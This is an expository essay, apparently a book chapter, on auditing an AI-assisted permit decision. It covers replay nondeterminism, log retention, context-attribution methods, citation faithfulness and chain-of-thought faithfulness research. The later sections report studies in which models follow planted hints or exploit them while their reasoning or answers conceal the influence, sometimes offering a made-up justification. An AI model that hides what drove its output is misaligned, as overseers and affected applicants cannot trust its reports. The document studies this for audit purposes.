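Even at a temperature of zero, a model can produce different texts from the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download. The researchers asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

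Differences between a replay and the original run start with rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,000 again, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,010. Servers process requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A replay on a quiet server may therefore give slightly different probabilities from the original run on a busy one. If two tokens are almost tied, the replay may pick the other one, and the rest of the text then builds on that choice. An office that rents its model can't solve this with better logging, because it doesn't know what other customers were sending.

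The variation can change answers as well as wording. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one model that writes a long reasoning trace, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations was about 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition and 1 point on a different set of mathematics problems. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation. Large commercial models may vary by a larger or smaller amount.

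Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem to rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish. Thinking Machines Lab considers that explanation incomplete, because the chip operations involved give identical results whenever the batch is identical. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) follows the lab's account. If the lab is right, making the calculation independent of batch size can fix the problem. When the lab did this, all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

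*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. It describes another method whose cost depends roughly on the share of requests that need exact repetition, so an office could pay for it only on permit decisions. But ordinary services do not yet offer this routinely, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes outputs at temperature zero that change with the batch.

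For now, an auditor should replay a case many times and compare the share of refusals rather than the wording. Even that share may vary slightly between machines. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that numerical variation changes the token probabilities themselves, so it may also affect results at temperatures above zero.

Searching the case file again may return different passages. If the office has since changed its passage length, installed a new embedding model or added documents, the letter's passage might rank 19th and reach the model this time. An auditor might then wrongly conclude that the model also received it the first time. Starting from the logged model input avoids this error because it already contains the passages. To repeat the original search faithfully, the office would have to keep the old index and the software that built it.

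An office that rents a model can replay a decision only while the provider keeps that version available. Once the provider withdraws it, the office can still read the log of the May decision, but nobody can test what the model would have recommended with the letter included. Running the provider's newer model would show only what that model recommends. An office that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can avoid this by archiving the weights, though it also needs compatible software and chips.

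### The costs of fuller logs

Storage is a weak objection to logging text. At four characters a token, the permit input takes about 72 kilobytes, so 100,000 such decisions a year would fill roughly 7 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Page images take more space. A file of 280 pages at 300 kilobytes each comes to 84 megabytes, or more than 8 terabytes for 100,000 cases. These figures multiply if a system calls a model dozens of times per case and copies the whole input each time. Ojewale and colleagues worry more about reading the logs, since a busy system can produce millions of records, too many for a person to go through without good search tools.

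Privacy is a more serious problem. A full log duplicates the case file, so engineers using it to find faults may see the applicant's bank statements when they have no need to. It also contains information about her relatives and her employer. OpenTelemetry attaches a warning about sensitive data to the input and output fields. Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to prefer metadata to raw text and to redact what they keep. That is sensible for most monitoring, but metadata alone usually can't show whether the letter reached the model. For decisions about people, a better compromise is to keep the full input in a separate store, let few people open it and log each access.

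Confidentiality is also a reason to withhold records. The software company may regard its prompts as trade secrets, and the office may not want applicants to learn which signs of fraud its instructions mention. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations exchange signed references and hashes instead of the underlying records. An auditor could then confirm that a record exists and has not changed, but a hash would not show the applicant what the model was told about her nationality, which is what she wants to know.

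The main reasons for deleting logs early are the risks of keeping them. Deleted data can't leak, and an office can't quietly reuse it to train a model or profile applicants. Logs also track staff. A record that an official opened a draft at 11:05 and signed it at 11:07 is useful in an appeal, but a manager could collect thousands of such records to push everyone towards spending two minutes on each file. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit logs to justify surveillance of workers. An old log also loses part of its value once the provider has withdrawn the model, because nobody can replay the log.

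But people often discover errors late. In the hospital scenario that Ojewale and colleagues describe, staff notice a pattern of missed follow-ups only several months after an AI note-writing assistant arrives. A fault that drops one letter in every hundred files may take longer to notice, since each refusal looks ordinary by itself. The applicant may also need the log years later, if another country asks about her earlier refusal. The office has an interest in deleting logs early, because they could prove it wrong.

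Ojewale and colleagues raise the question of how long to keep logs but do not answer it. Subject to any legal minimum, different parts of an entry could be kept for different lengths of time. The file list, versions, scores and fingerprints reveal less than the documents do, so the office could keep them for many years. It could delete the full input once the time for a challenge has passed, and suspend deletion while a challenge is under way. To allow for this, the software needs to chain only a fingerprint of the text from the start, because a record chained from the full text cannot be verified after the text is deleted.

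## Testing which inputs changed the output

When the decision log shows that the employer's letter reached the model, the office can test whether the letter affected the recommendation. It replays the case with and without the letter and compares how often the model recommends refusal. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many faults of language models are difficult or impossible to detect without comparing responses to related inputs. One of their examples is a model whose answers shift towards the user's opinion, though each looks reasonable on its own.

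### The removal test

The office deletes the letter from a copy of the logged model input, then runs the original and the copy many times at the original settings. It should not delete document 31 from the case file and search again, because the search would add a different passage to bring the total back to 20, and the inputs would then differ in two ways.

Suppose the log comes from a run in which the letter did reach the model. In 50 replays with the letter, the model recommends refusal 31 times, or 62 per cent. In 50 replays without it, the model recommends refusal 32 times, or 64 per cent. The letter seems to make no difference, but these figures settle nothing. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is

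√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 50) ≈ 0.097

or almost 10 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval reaches about twice that far in each direction. The results therefore fit a letter that lowers the chance of refusal by 21 points, and they also fit one that raises it by 17.

Researchers usually plan a test so that it gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases without an effect and detects an effect of the chosen size in 80 per cent of cases. If the true refusal rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs on each side is roughly

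n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

An office that wants to detect a 10-point change should plan on roughly 350 to 380 runs with the letter and as many without it. A rise from 62 to 72 per cent requires about 343 runs on each side, and a fall from 62 to 52 per cent requires about 381. Detecting a true difference of 2 points would require more than 9,000 on each side.

At 17,900 tokens a run, 760 runs process about 13.6 million tokens. An office could pay for that in a disputed case, but could hardly do so for every file. Testing all 40 documents would cost far more. At the 5 per cent threshold, about two of 40 irrelevant documents would also seem to matter by chance.

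The office can also edit the letter so that the employer declines to hold the job, which tests whether the promise mattered. Deletion alone can't show this, because a change in the output could also come from losing the letterhead or from having no letter at all.

### Evidence that appears twice

Suppose an amendment to the applicant's contract also promises her the job, and either the amendment or the letter is enough for the model to recommend approval. If the office removes only one, the model relies on the other and still recommends approval. Both documents therefore score 0, although removing both would lead to a refusal. This is the main exception to the definition of reliance.

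Such repetition is common in long documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long files such as company reports, using a benchmark that marks where each answer appears. In their main sample, 19.5 per cent of the questions depended on a fact that also appeared elsewhere in the file. They then gave four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, six-page inputs in which the fact appeared at least twice. When they hid only the marked copy, 76 to 94 per cent of the previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20 to 53 per cent when they hid every copy they had found.

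In 41 to 56 per cent of cases, hiding the fact in one place suggested that the answer did not depend on it, but hiding all the copies changed the answer. The researchers tested only 25 to 32 questions per model and did not choose them at random. Hiding random lines of the same total area had a much smaller effect, though, so the loss of text alone does not explain the result. The immigration office could run the same check by deleting an irrelevant document about as long as the letter.

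In the permit case, the office should remove the promise from the letter, the amendment and any other document that repeats it. Finding every copy is hard, since the automatic detector that Yuan and colleagues built found only about half of the pages with copies. Even removing every copy shows only that the model depended on the promise. If both documents contain it, no combination of deletions can show which one the model used.

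The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides a joint result among those who contributed to it. Call the letter A and the amendment B. Let v be 1 if the model recommends approval with a given set of these documents and 0 if it recommends refusal. Then v(none) = 0 and v(A) = v(B) = v(A,B) = 1. The calculation adds the documents in every possible order and records what each one contributes:

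- If A comes first, it adds v(A) − v(none) = 1, and B then adds v(A,B) − v(A) = 0.
- If B comes first, it adds v(B) − v(none) = 1, and A then adds v(A,B) − v(B) = 0.

The average for A is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and the average for B is the same. The two averages add up to 1, the full difference the documents make together.

This is an improvement on two zeros, but it is easy to misread. One half is the letter's share under one rule for dividing credit, and quite different situations produce the same share. It does not mean that the model had a 50 per cent chance of using the letter, or that removing the letter would halve the chance of approval.

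| Situation | v(A) | v(B) | v(A,B) | Loss from removing A alone | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each adds 50 points to the chance of approval | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The applicant needs to know which row describes her case, because software that drops the letter will cause a refusal if the model needs both documents but will do no harm if either is enough. An auditor should therefore report the results for each combination as well as the Shapley value. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) takes a similar approach to models that process images and text. It runs the model on each of two inputs alone and checks whether each answer matches the answer from both together. If both match, either input was enough.

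Testing every combination of documents takes four tests for two documents and more than a trillion for 40. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents and acknowledges that the computation is feasible only for small numbers of them. It also assumes that the documents are independent, which it calls unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

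### Cheaper estimates of influence

An office that can read the model's token probabilities can compute, in a single pass, the probability the model assigns to a given text, such as the original recommendation. Testing 20 passages by removing one at a time then takes 21 passes, including one with the full input, instead of hundreds of runs.

However, the model computes the probability of each word given the earlier words of the output. In the permit case, the draft begins "Limited evidence of ties to home country", and after that "Recommend refusal" may be almost certain with or without the letter. If the office scores only those two words, it will miss any influence the letter had on the first sentence. A long reasoning trace causes the same problem, so it is safer to have the model write everything again, although that brings back the random variation and the need for hundreds of runs.

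Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a method for estimating the influence of many sentences at once:

1. The software splits the documents in the input into pieces, usually sentences.
2. It makes 32 or more versions of the input and leaves each piece out of about half of them at random.
3. For each version, it computes the probability p of the original output and converts it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
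4. It fits a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the pieces present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

Suppose the output is a refusal and the sentence with the employer's promise gets a weight of −0.9. Including that sentence multiplies the odds of refusal by e^(−0.9), or about 0.41. If the probability of refusal is 90 per cent without the sentence, including it lowers the odds from 9 to about 3.7 and the probability to 79 per cent.

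Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 versions. In one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because only a few sentences affected the answer. The method also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential piece more than 95 per cent of the time. An immigration office could use it to check an applicant's document for hidden instructions to approve the application.

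The linear formula assumes that influences add up, which is false when two documents contain the same fact. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on such inputs, the marked passage scored about a third as high as when the fact appeared only once, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. An auditor who looked only at the top five pieces would usually miss it. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition can also inflate credit, and that removal scores can concentrate on the question itself, since the model can't answer without one. In the permit case, the office's instructions might get the highest score although they are not evidence.

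Using attention weights or gradients takes even less computation. For attention, the software averages each token's weights across all layers and adds up the results for each passage, without running the model again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this method performed almost as well as ContextCite on one small model, Llama-3-8B, but poorly on another, Phi-3-mini. An office can't know in advance whether it will work well on its own model.

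A gradient measures how much the probability of the output would change if the numbers that represent a token changed very slightly. The software runs the calculation forwards once and backwards once, then adds up the sizes of the gradients for each passage. Deleting a letter is a larger change, and according to *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), local approximations like this one can underestimate its effect. The paper adds that formulas like ContextCite's can fail when pieces of the input interact.

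That paper offers an algorithm that estimates the effect of removing each piece, with a mathematical guarantee. The number of runs depends on how much error the user will accept, not on the number of pieces. The guarantee holds only if the model has a property called stability, and the published test of accuracy used a model with only a billion parameters. Even a perfect version would give the letter and the amendment 0 each, because it estimates the same quantity as the removal test.

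| Method | Passes for 20 passages | Shows whether a passage helped or hurt | Result if A and B are each enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 21 | Yes | 0 for each |
| Exact Shapley value | 1,048,576 | Yes | 1/2 for each |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Yes | Splits the credit |
| Attention weights | 1 | No | Varies with the model |
| Size of gradients | 1 forwards, 1 backwards | No | Varies with the model |

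Every method in the table except the sampled removal test needs access that many commercial providers do not give. An office that rents its model may be able to read a few token probabilities, but it usually can't read attention weights or gradients.

A further difficulty is that a model may already have learned a document's contents in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models further on cybersecurity texts. They then gave the models inputs that mixed passages from those texts with passages not used in this training. They adapted ContextCite and three other methods to sort the passages into the two groups. The best result was 52 per cent correct, compared with 50 for guessing. The extra training also changed which passages the methods ranked highest.

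Trinh and colleagues call these scores unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model already knows the fact. That seems the wrong standard for auditing a decision. If removing a passage would change nothing, a score near zero correctly measures reliance. The mistake is to read the low score as proof that the passage is irrelevant. This will rarely affect the employer's letter, which is almost certainly not in the training data. It is more likely to affect a published report on the economy of the applicant's home country, which may well be in the data.

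### Citations that support a statement and citations that caused it

Many systems put a reference after each sentence they write. If the draft reads "The employer will hold her position [31]", the official can open document 31 and check whether it supports the sentence. Even if it does, the model may have taken the fact from elsewhere and added the reference afterwards.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally affected the statement. The paper uses the term post-rationalisation for cases where the model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees.

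To look for this, the researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer from documents. They asked it real questions that people had typed into a search engine and gave it five Wikipedia passages per question, which it cited in its answer. They then copied a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, to the end of another document and asked again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" gave no reason on its own to cite that document.

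The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57 per cent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else. These figures cover only the 63 to 70 per cent of cases in which the model repeated the original statement. They show that a model can cite a document because it contains matching words. Because the researchers planted those words, the 57 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

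A later study, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and got lower rates. It also added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. Across three question sets based on Wikipedia, citations moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage in 9 to 15 per cent of cases. On a fourth set, based on web pages, they moved in 3 per cent.

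The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of such a passage counts, the rate is 79 to 90 per cent with the planted words and 100 per cent without them, so the planted words do not explain the high rate. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers, and none cited more faithfully. They concede that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it might only be following the instruction to use the passages.

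Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid this ambiguity by replacing a value, usually a date, in every retrieved passage and asking the question again. A model that gave the new value had used the passages, and one that gave the old value had used its memory. In six small models, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached a citation to 89 to 100 per cent of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to claims that came from the passages.

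The rates depend heavily on details of the test. For one model, the rate was 4.6 per cent for date changes of two to five years and 16.3 per cent for changes of more than a century. An earlier version of the test left the old dates in the passage titles, where the models could still read them, and this roughly doubled the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues used software that judges whether one text implies another to check whether the cited passage supported the claim, but it separated the two kinds of claim no better than chance. Their explanation, that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, does not fit their own test. The altered passages no longer contained the old date, so a good checker should have detected the conflict. The explanation does apply to an ordinary case file. If the passage and the model's memory agree, even a perfect check of support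 can't show which one produced the sentence.

The best of the ten detection methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages. It also measured mainly what the model could produce from memory. One model could produce the value from memory for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. Even at the method's best setting, fewer than half of its warnings were correct.

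*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes that researchers have to look inside a model to tell whether it used a document, because it can write identical text from memory. Until such methods work on large commercial models, an office can at least check separately, as *ProvenAI* (2026) does, whether the answer is right, whether the citations match the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or the citations.

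### From the replay to the original decision

All these tests show what the system does when rerun, often on an input it never received in the original case. The office has to infer from them what happened in May. Even when the model version is still available and the replay is otherwise sound, that inference can be weaker than it appears from the figures.

Suppose thousands of replays show that the model recommends refusal in 70 per cent of runs with the letter and 90 per cent without it, and the log shows that the software dropped the letter from the original input. If 100 runs without the letter were repeated with it, using the same random draws, approvals would rise from 10 to 30. At most 10 of those 30 would have been approvals already, so the letter would have reversed between 20 and 30 of the 90 refusals. There is therefore a 22 to 33 per cent chance that it would have reversed this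 applicant's refusal. She can prove that the error cut her chance of a favourable recommendation from 30 to 10 per cent, but the model would probably have recommended refusal even with the letter.

A model can also react to the alteration itself. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the largest Qwen model gave both dates and objected to the source in about a quarter of cases. It had detected that something was wrong with the passages. If a permit file lists 40 documents but contains 39, the model could react similarly, and the office might mistake that reaction for the effect of the letter. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added words do not change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

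The replay also covers only the model's draft. If the official opened the employer's letter before she signed, she may have refused for her own reasons, and rerunning the model cannot show how much weight she gave the letter.

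## Whether a model's written reasoning names what influenced it

Testing reliance by replay takes hundreds of runs and requires a model version that the provider still offers, while reading the reasoning trace takes a few minutes. If the trace in the permit case contains the sentence "the employer's letter is undated and deserves little weight", the applicant can dispute that assessment. If the trace never mentions the letter, she needs to know whether the omission means the letter had no effect. Researchers study this by planting a known influence in the input and checking whether the trace mentions it.

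### The hint experiment

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint in the input that points to another option, for example a sentence in which a professor favours C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the traces in those cases credit the hint.

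Researchers call the resulting share the faithfulness rate. Eftekharizadeh's test with a supposed expert was a version of this experiment, applied to explanations the models gave after answering.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the design to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that such cues changed models' answers while the written reasoning left them out. In 2025 Anthropic applied the design to two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before they answer. When the cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

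Young extended the experiment to 12 models that anyone can download, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, for a total of 41,832 runs. The 498 questions came from two standard exam-style test sets, and each hint pointed to a wrong option chosen at random. One of the six kinds of hint reordered the options and rarely worked. The other five added text and changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs that contained them. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the traces and judged that 69.7 per cent of them credited the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

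| Hint | Credited, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Credited, according to word search and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
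| Someone broke into the answer key and found this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The last column comes from a second method, in which software searched each trace for telltale phrases and three other language models voted on the traces where it found none. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. The two methods differ most on the professor, by 43 percentage points. The word search counts any mention of him, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on his opinion. A trace can mention the professor and then argue for C on what look like medical grounds. In the permit case, a trace that only lists the employer's letter among the documents received would pass the word search but fail the test of whether the reasoning depended on the letter, which is the test the applicant needs.

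Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model account for the difference. A faithfulness rate therefore describes a model under one test, so an office can't apply a published rate for its model to permit files.

Young ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint. A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so some answers probably moved to the hinted option by chance. The hint did not influence those answers, so counting its omission from the trace as unfaithful makes the models look less faithful than they are. Repeating the runs, as in the removal test, would reduce the problem.

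The models most often acknowledged the break-in and grader hints, which look the most improper. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. If this pattern extends to case files, it would disadvantage the applicant, because a model may use ordinary, helpful evidence, such as an employer's letter, without mentioning it.

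### From the trace to the answer

A trace that credits an influence helps only readers who can see the trace. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), uses the same 12 models and questions but searches the trace and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer, out of roughly 35,000 responses. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4 per cent of these cases (5,820), in both places in 32.4 per cent (3,402), in neither in 11.8 per cent (1,236), and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent (48). When the trace contained hint words, the answer left them out 63 per cent of the time.

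On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash's trace contained correct reasoning for A, followed by a note that the answer key listed C, and ended with C. The visible answer was only the letter "C". On a question about diabetes and catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained support for option B, but its answer gave a physiological argument for the hinted option D that was not in the trace. The second case is much worse for a reader, who would assume the argument was the model's reason.

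Young reports that in the models that omit the influence most often, most of the omissions are single-letter answers. This weakens the headline figure, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer. A model that replies "C" has followed the instruction, even though its reply contains no reason. The share of cases where only the reasoning trace named the influence ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash, partly because some models explain their choice and others just state it. An assessment in a permit case has to give reasons, so the rate there could be quite different.

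The word search is also crude. It misses paraphrases, which is why Young calls it conservative, but its lists include common words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation". A trace of several thousand tokens may contain one of these without referring to the hint, which would inflate the trace-only share. As the paper describes it, a case also counts if the model gave the hinted wrong answer, even if it would have given that answer without the hint.

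These objections do not change the finding that a reasoning trace often mentions an influence that the answer omits, and that the reverse almost never happens. If the immigration office logs only the draft assessment, it may be discarding the only text that mentions the letter.

### Text planted in the trace

Tests that put hints in the input don't show whether the trace itself affects the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this by planting text inside the trace, where the model processes it as its own earlier reasoning. They asked three models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without planted text, an expected item such as Einstein appeared more than 99 per cent of the time. They then planted either a plausible reason to leave him out, that pseudoscientific groups had exploited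 his name, or an extreme one, that the model hated humans.

The experiment produced 45,000 lists, 100 for each combination of question, model and condition. After planting the text, the researchers asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Lists that kept the item, extreme reason | Disclosure, extreme reason | Lists that kept the item, plausible reason | Disclosure, plausible reason |
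|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Far fewer lists kept the item, which is good evidence that a trace can influence the output. The sentence in the permit trace that gives the letter little weight may therefore have pushed the recommendation towards refusal.

Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 replies to the follow-up question, the same as the number of lists with planted text, so they may have asked it even when a model had kept the item. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6 per cent of the lists with a plausible reason. If none of those replies counted as disclosure, its rate among the changed lists would be about 63 per cent instead of 35.3. The same correction would barely change the results for Qwen3-8B, which usually invented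 another explanation, or the low rates for extreme reasons.

An official who reads the draft might ask the software, "Why didn't you mention the employer's letter?" This is almost the same question, and the answer may have no connection to why the letter was left out.

### The information-flow account

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (May 2026) look for a test that does not require planting anything. They divide a run into the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer travels from the prompt into the trace and from the trace into the answer. Information can also travel straight from prompt to answer, because the model still has the whole prompt available when it writes the answer. They call this direct route a shortcut, and a trace can look sensible even when the shortcut determines the answer.

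The account sets three conditions for a faithful trace.

**Sufficiency** means that the trace settles the answer. The measure is the entropy H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the trace. Suppose a second model reads only the permit trace and gives refusal a probability of 95 per cent. The entropy is then

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

If a vague trace leaves the probability of refusal at 60 per cent, the outcome has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two outcomes.

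**Completeness** means that the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the trace is known, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. To test this, Jia and colleagues block the model's attention from the answer to the prompt, so that the answer can draw on the prompt only through the trace. They then measure how far the probabilities shift, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If refusal has a probability of 90 per cent normally and 60 per cent with the prompt blocked, the divergence is

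0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits

Something in the case file was pushing towards refusal without passing through the trace. A complete trace would give a figure near zero.

**Necessity** means that changing the trace would change the answer. To test this, the researchers block attention from the answer to the trace and measure the shift in the same way. A trace can be sufficient without being necessary, for instance if the model was already going to refuse before it wrote a justification for refusing.

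The paper also uses gradients to measure completeness and necessity, comparing the share of the gradient on the prompt's tokens with the share on the trace's tokens. A large share on the prompt suggests a shortcut.

To check the measures, the researchers took exam questions on which a hint had changed the answer and had four large models judge whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. The judges found acknowledgement in 89.4 per cent of traces from Qwen3-8B and 54.3 per cent from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the divergence measure of necessity ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher. The test is weak because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly.

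The reversed result may point to a problem with the account. A trace that contains "the professor favours C, so I will choose C" names the influence correctly. But if someone removes the trace, the hint is still in the prompt and the model will probably still choose C. An accurate report of a shortcut can therefore fail a test of whether the trace was necessary for the answer. The applicant mainly wants the trace to name what mattered, and it can do that even if the model would have made the same recommendation without it.

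Jia and colleagues also found that the divergence measure of completeness becomes unreliable when the model assigns nearly all of its probability to one answer, as it may in many routine refusals. The gradient measures are more reliable in those cases, but computing them requires access to the model's weights.

Their training experiments give some reason for hope, because they show that how openly a model writes about its influences depends partly on training, which its developer controls. The researchers trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training for correct answers, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its traces seldom mentioned them. When the researchers changed the training so that only the trace's tokens directly shaped the update, the traces mentioned the guesses much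 more often. They then used the changed method to train a larger model on mathematics problems without hints, and tested it on problems with wrong hints. The method did not make the model less likely to follow the hints, but when it did follow them, its traces reflected them, at least implicitly, about 90 per cent of the time.

### Steps that look important

Even when a trace affects the answer, it does not show which sentence did so. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in mathematical traces. They cut the trace off before and after a step, let the model finish 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps began by suggesting there might be an error. The first changed nothing, but the second, in which the model found a wrong sign in a coordinate,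 raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

The researchers then had other language models read the traces and pick out the important steps. These judges did better than chance, but the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given random measurement error. Important steps were rare, making up under 2 per cent of the total in the main test. Judges with special training improved most on traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55 to 60 per cent of the steps that the better trained judges ranked in their top 0.5 per cent were important, compared with 8 to 16 per cent in traces that ended correctly. Du and colleagues used small models and tested no human readers, so an official reading a permit trace might do better or worse, though she would be working from the same text, which doesn't mark the decisive sentence.

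They also repeated the hint experiment with 100 anecdotes about people who had behaved badly, adding a cue that the narrator was not in the wrong. The cue raised the model's agreement with that verdict from 37 to 95 per cent. At least one reasoning step mattered in 58 per cent of traces without the cue, but in only 15 per cent with it. In most of the cued cases, the answer was effectively determined before the model wrote anything, and even a sentence that mentioned the cue had no measurable effect. If a missing document or the applicant's nationality determines the permit recommendation in the same way, three careful paragraphs about her ties to home may have no effect on it.

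A step can get a low score even if the model needed it. Du and colleagues point out that a model may have to work out part of a logical expression to get the right result, but if it does so reliably, the step adds nothing to the probability of the answer.

### Are planted hints a fair test?

Critics of these experiments have a good point about the hints, which Du and colleagues call unnatural. A real permit application would not include a note about a stolen answer key. A trace could also omit a stray remark by a professor and still describe a long calculation correctly. According to Young's summary, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, argued more broadly in August 2025 that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful in the narrow sense. Du and colleagues credit METR and others with a related observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model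 cannot do the task without it.

A model that can't multiply two long numbers in one step has to write down intermediate results, and its answer then depends on them. A model given a hint can copy the hinted letter directly from the prompt without working anything out, so the hint experiment tests written reasoning where it is least needed.

Later tests partly support this. Du and colleagues found at least one important step in nearly every trace for the hardest mathematics competition they used, and in fewer traces for easier problems. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared school mathematics with everyday common-sense questions. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to exploit hints and looked for contradictions between its trace and its answer. In mathematics, 79 per cent of the answers that depended on a hint contradicted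 the last step of the calculation, compared with 4 per cent of the others. In the common-sense questions, the trace omitted the chosen option in only 26 per cent of the hint-dependent cases and 7 per cent of the rest. Several lines of reasoning can support the same everyday answer, so the model could easily write one that fitted the hint.

A permit decision is much closer to the common-sense questions. Deciding whether someone has strong ties to home takes judgement and almost no calculation, and the same file can support a sensible justification for either result. The model may not need the trace to reach "refuse". The applicant can therefore take little reassurance from METR's argument on the point that decided her case, and a trace that omits the letter is still weak evidence that the letter had no effect.

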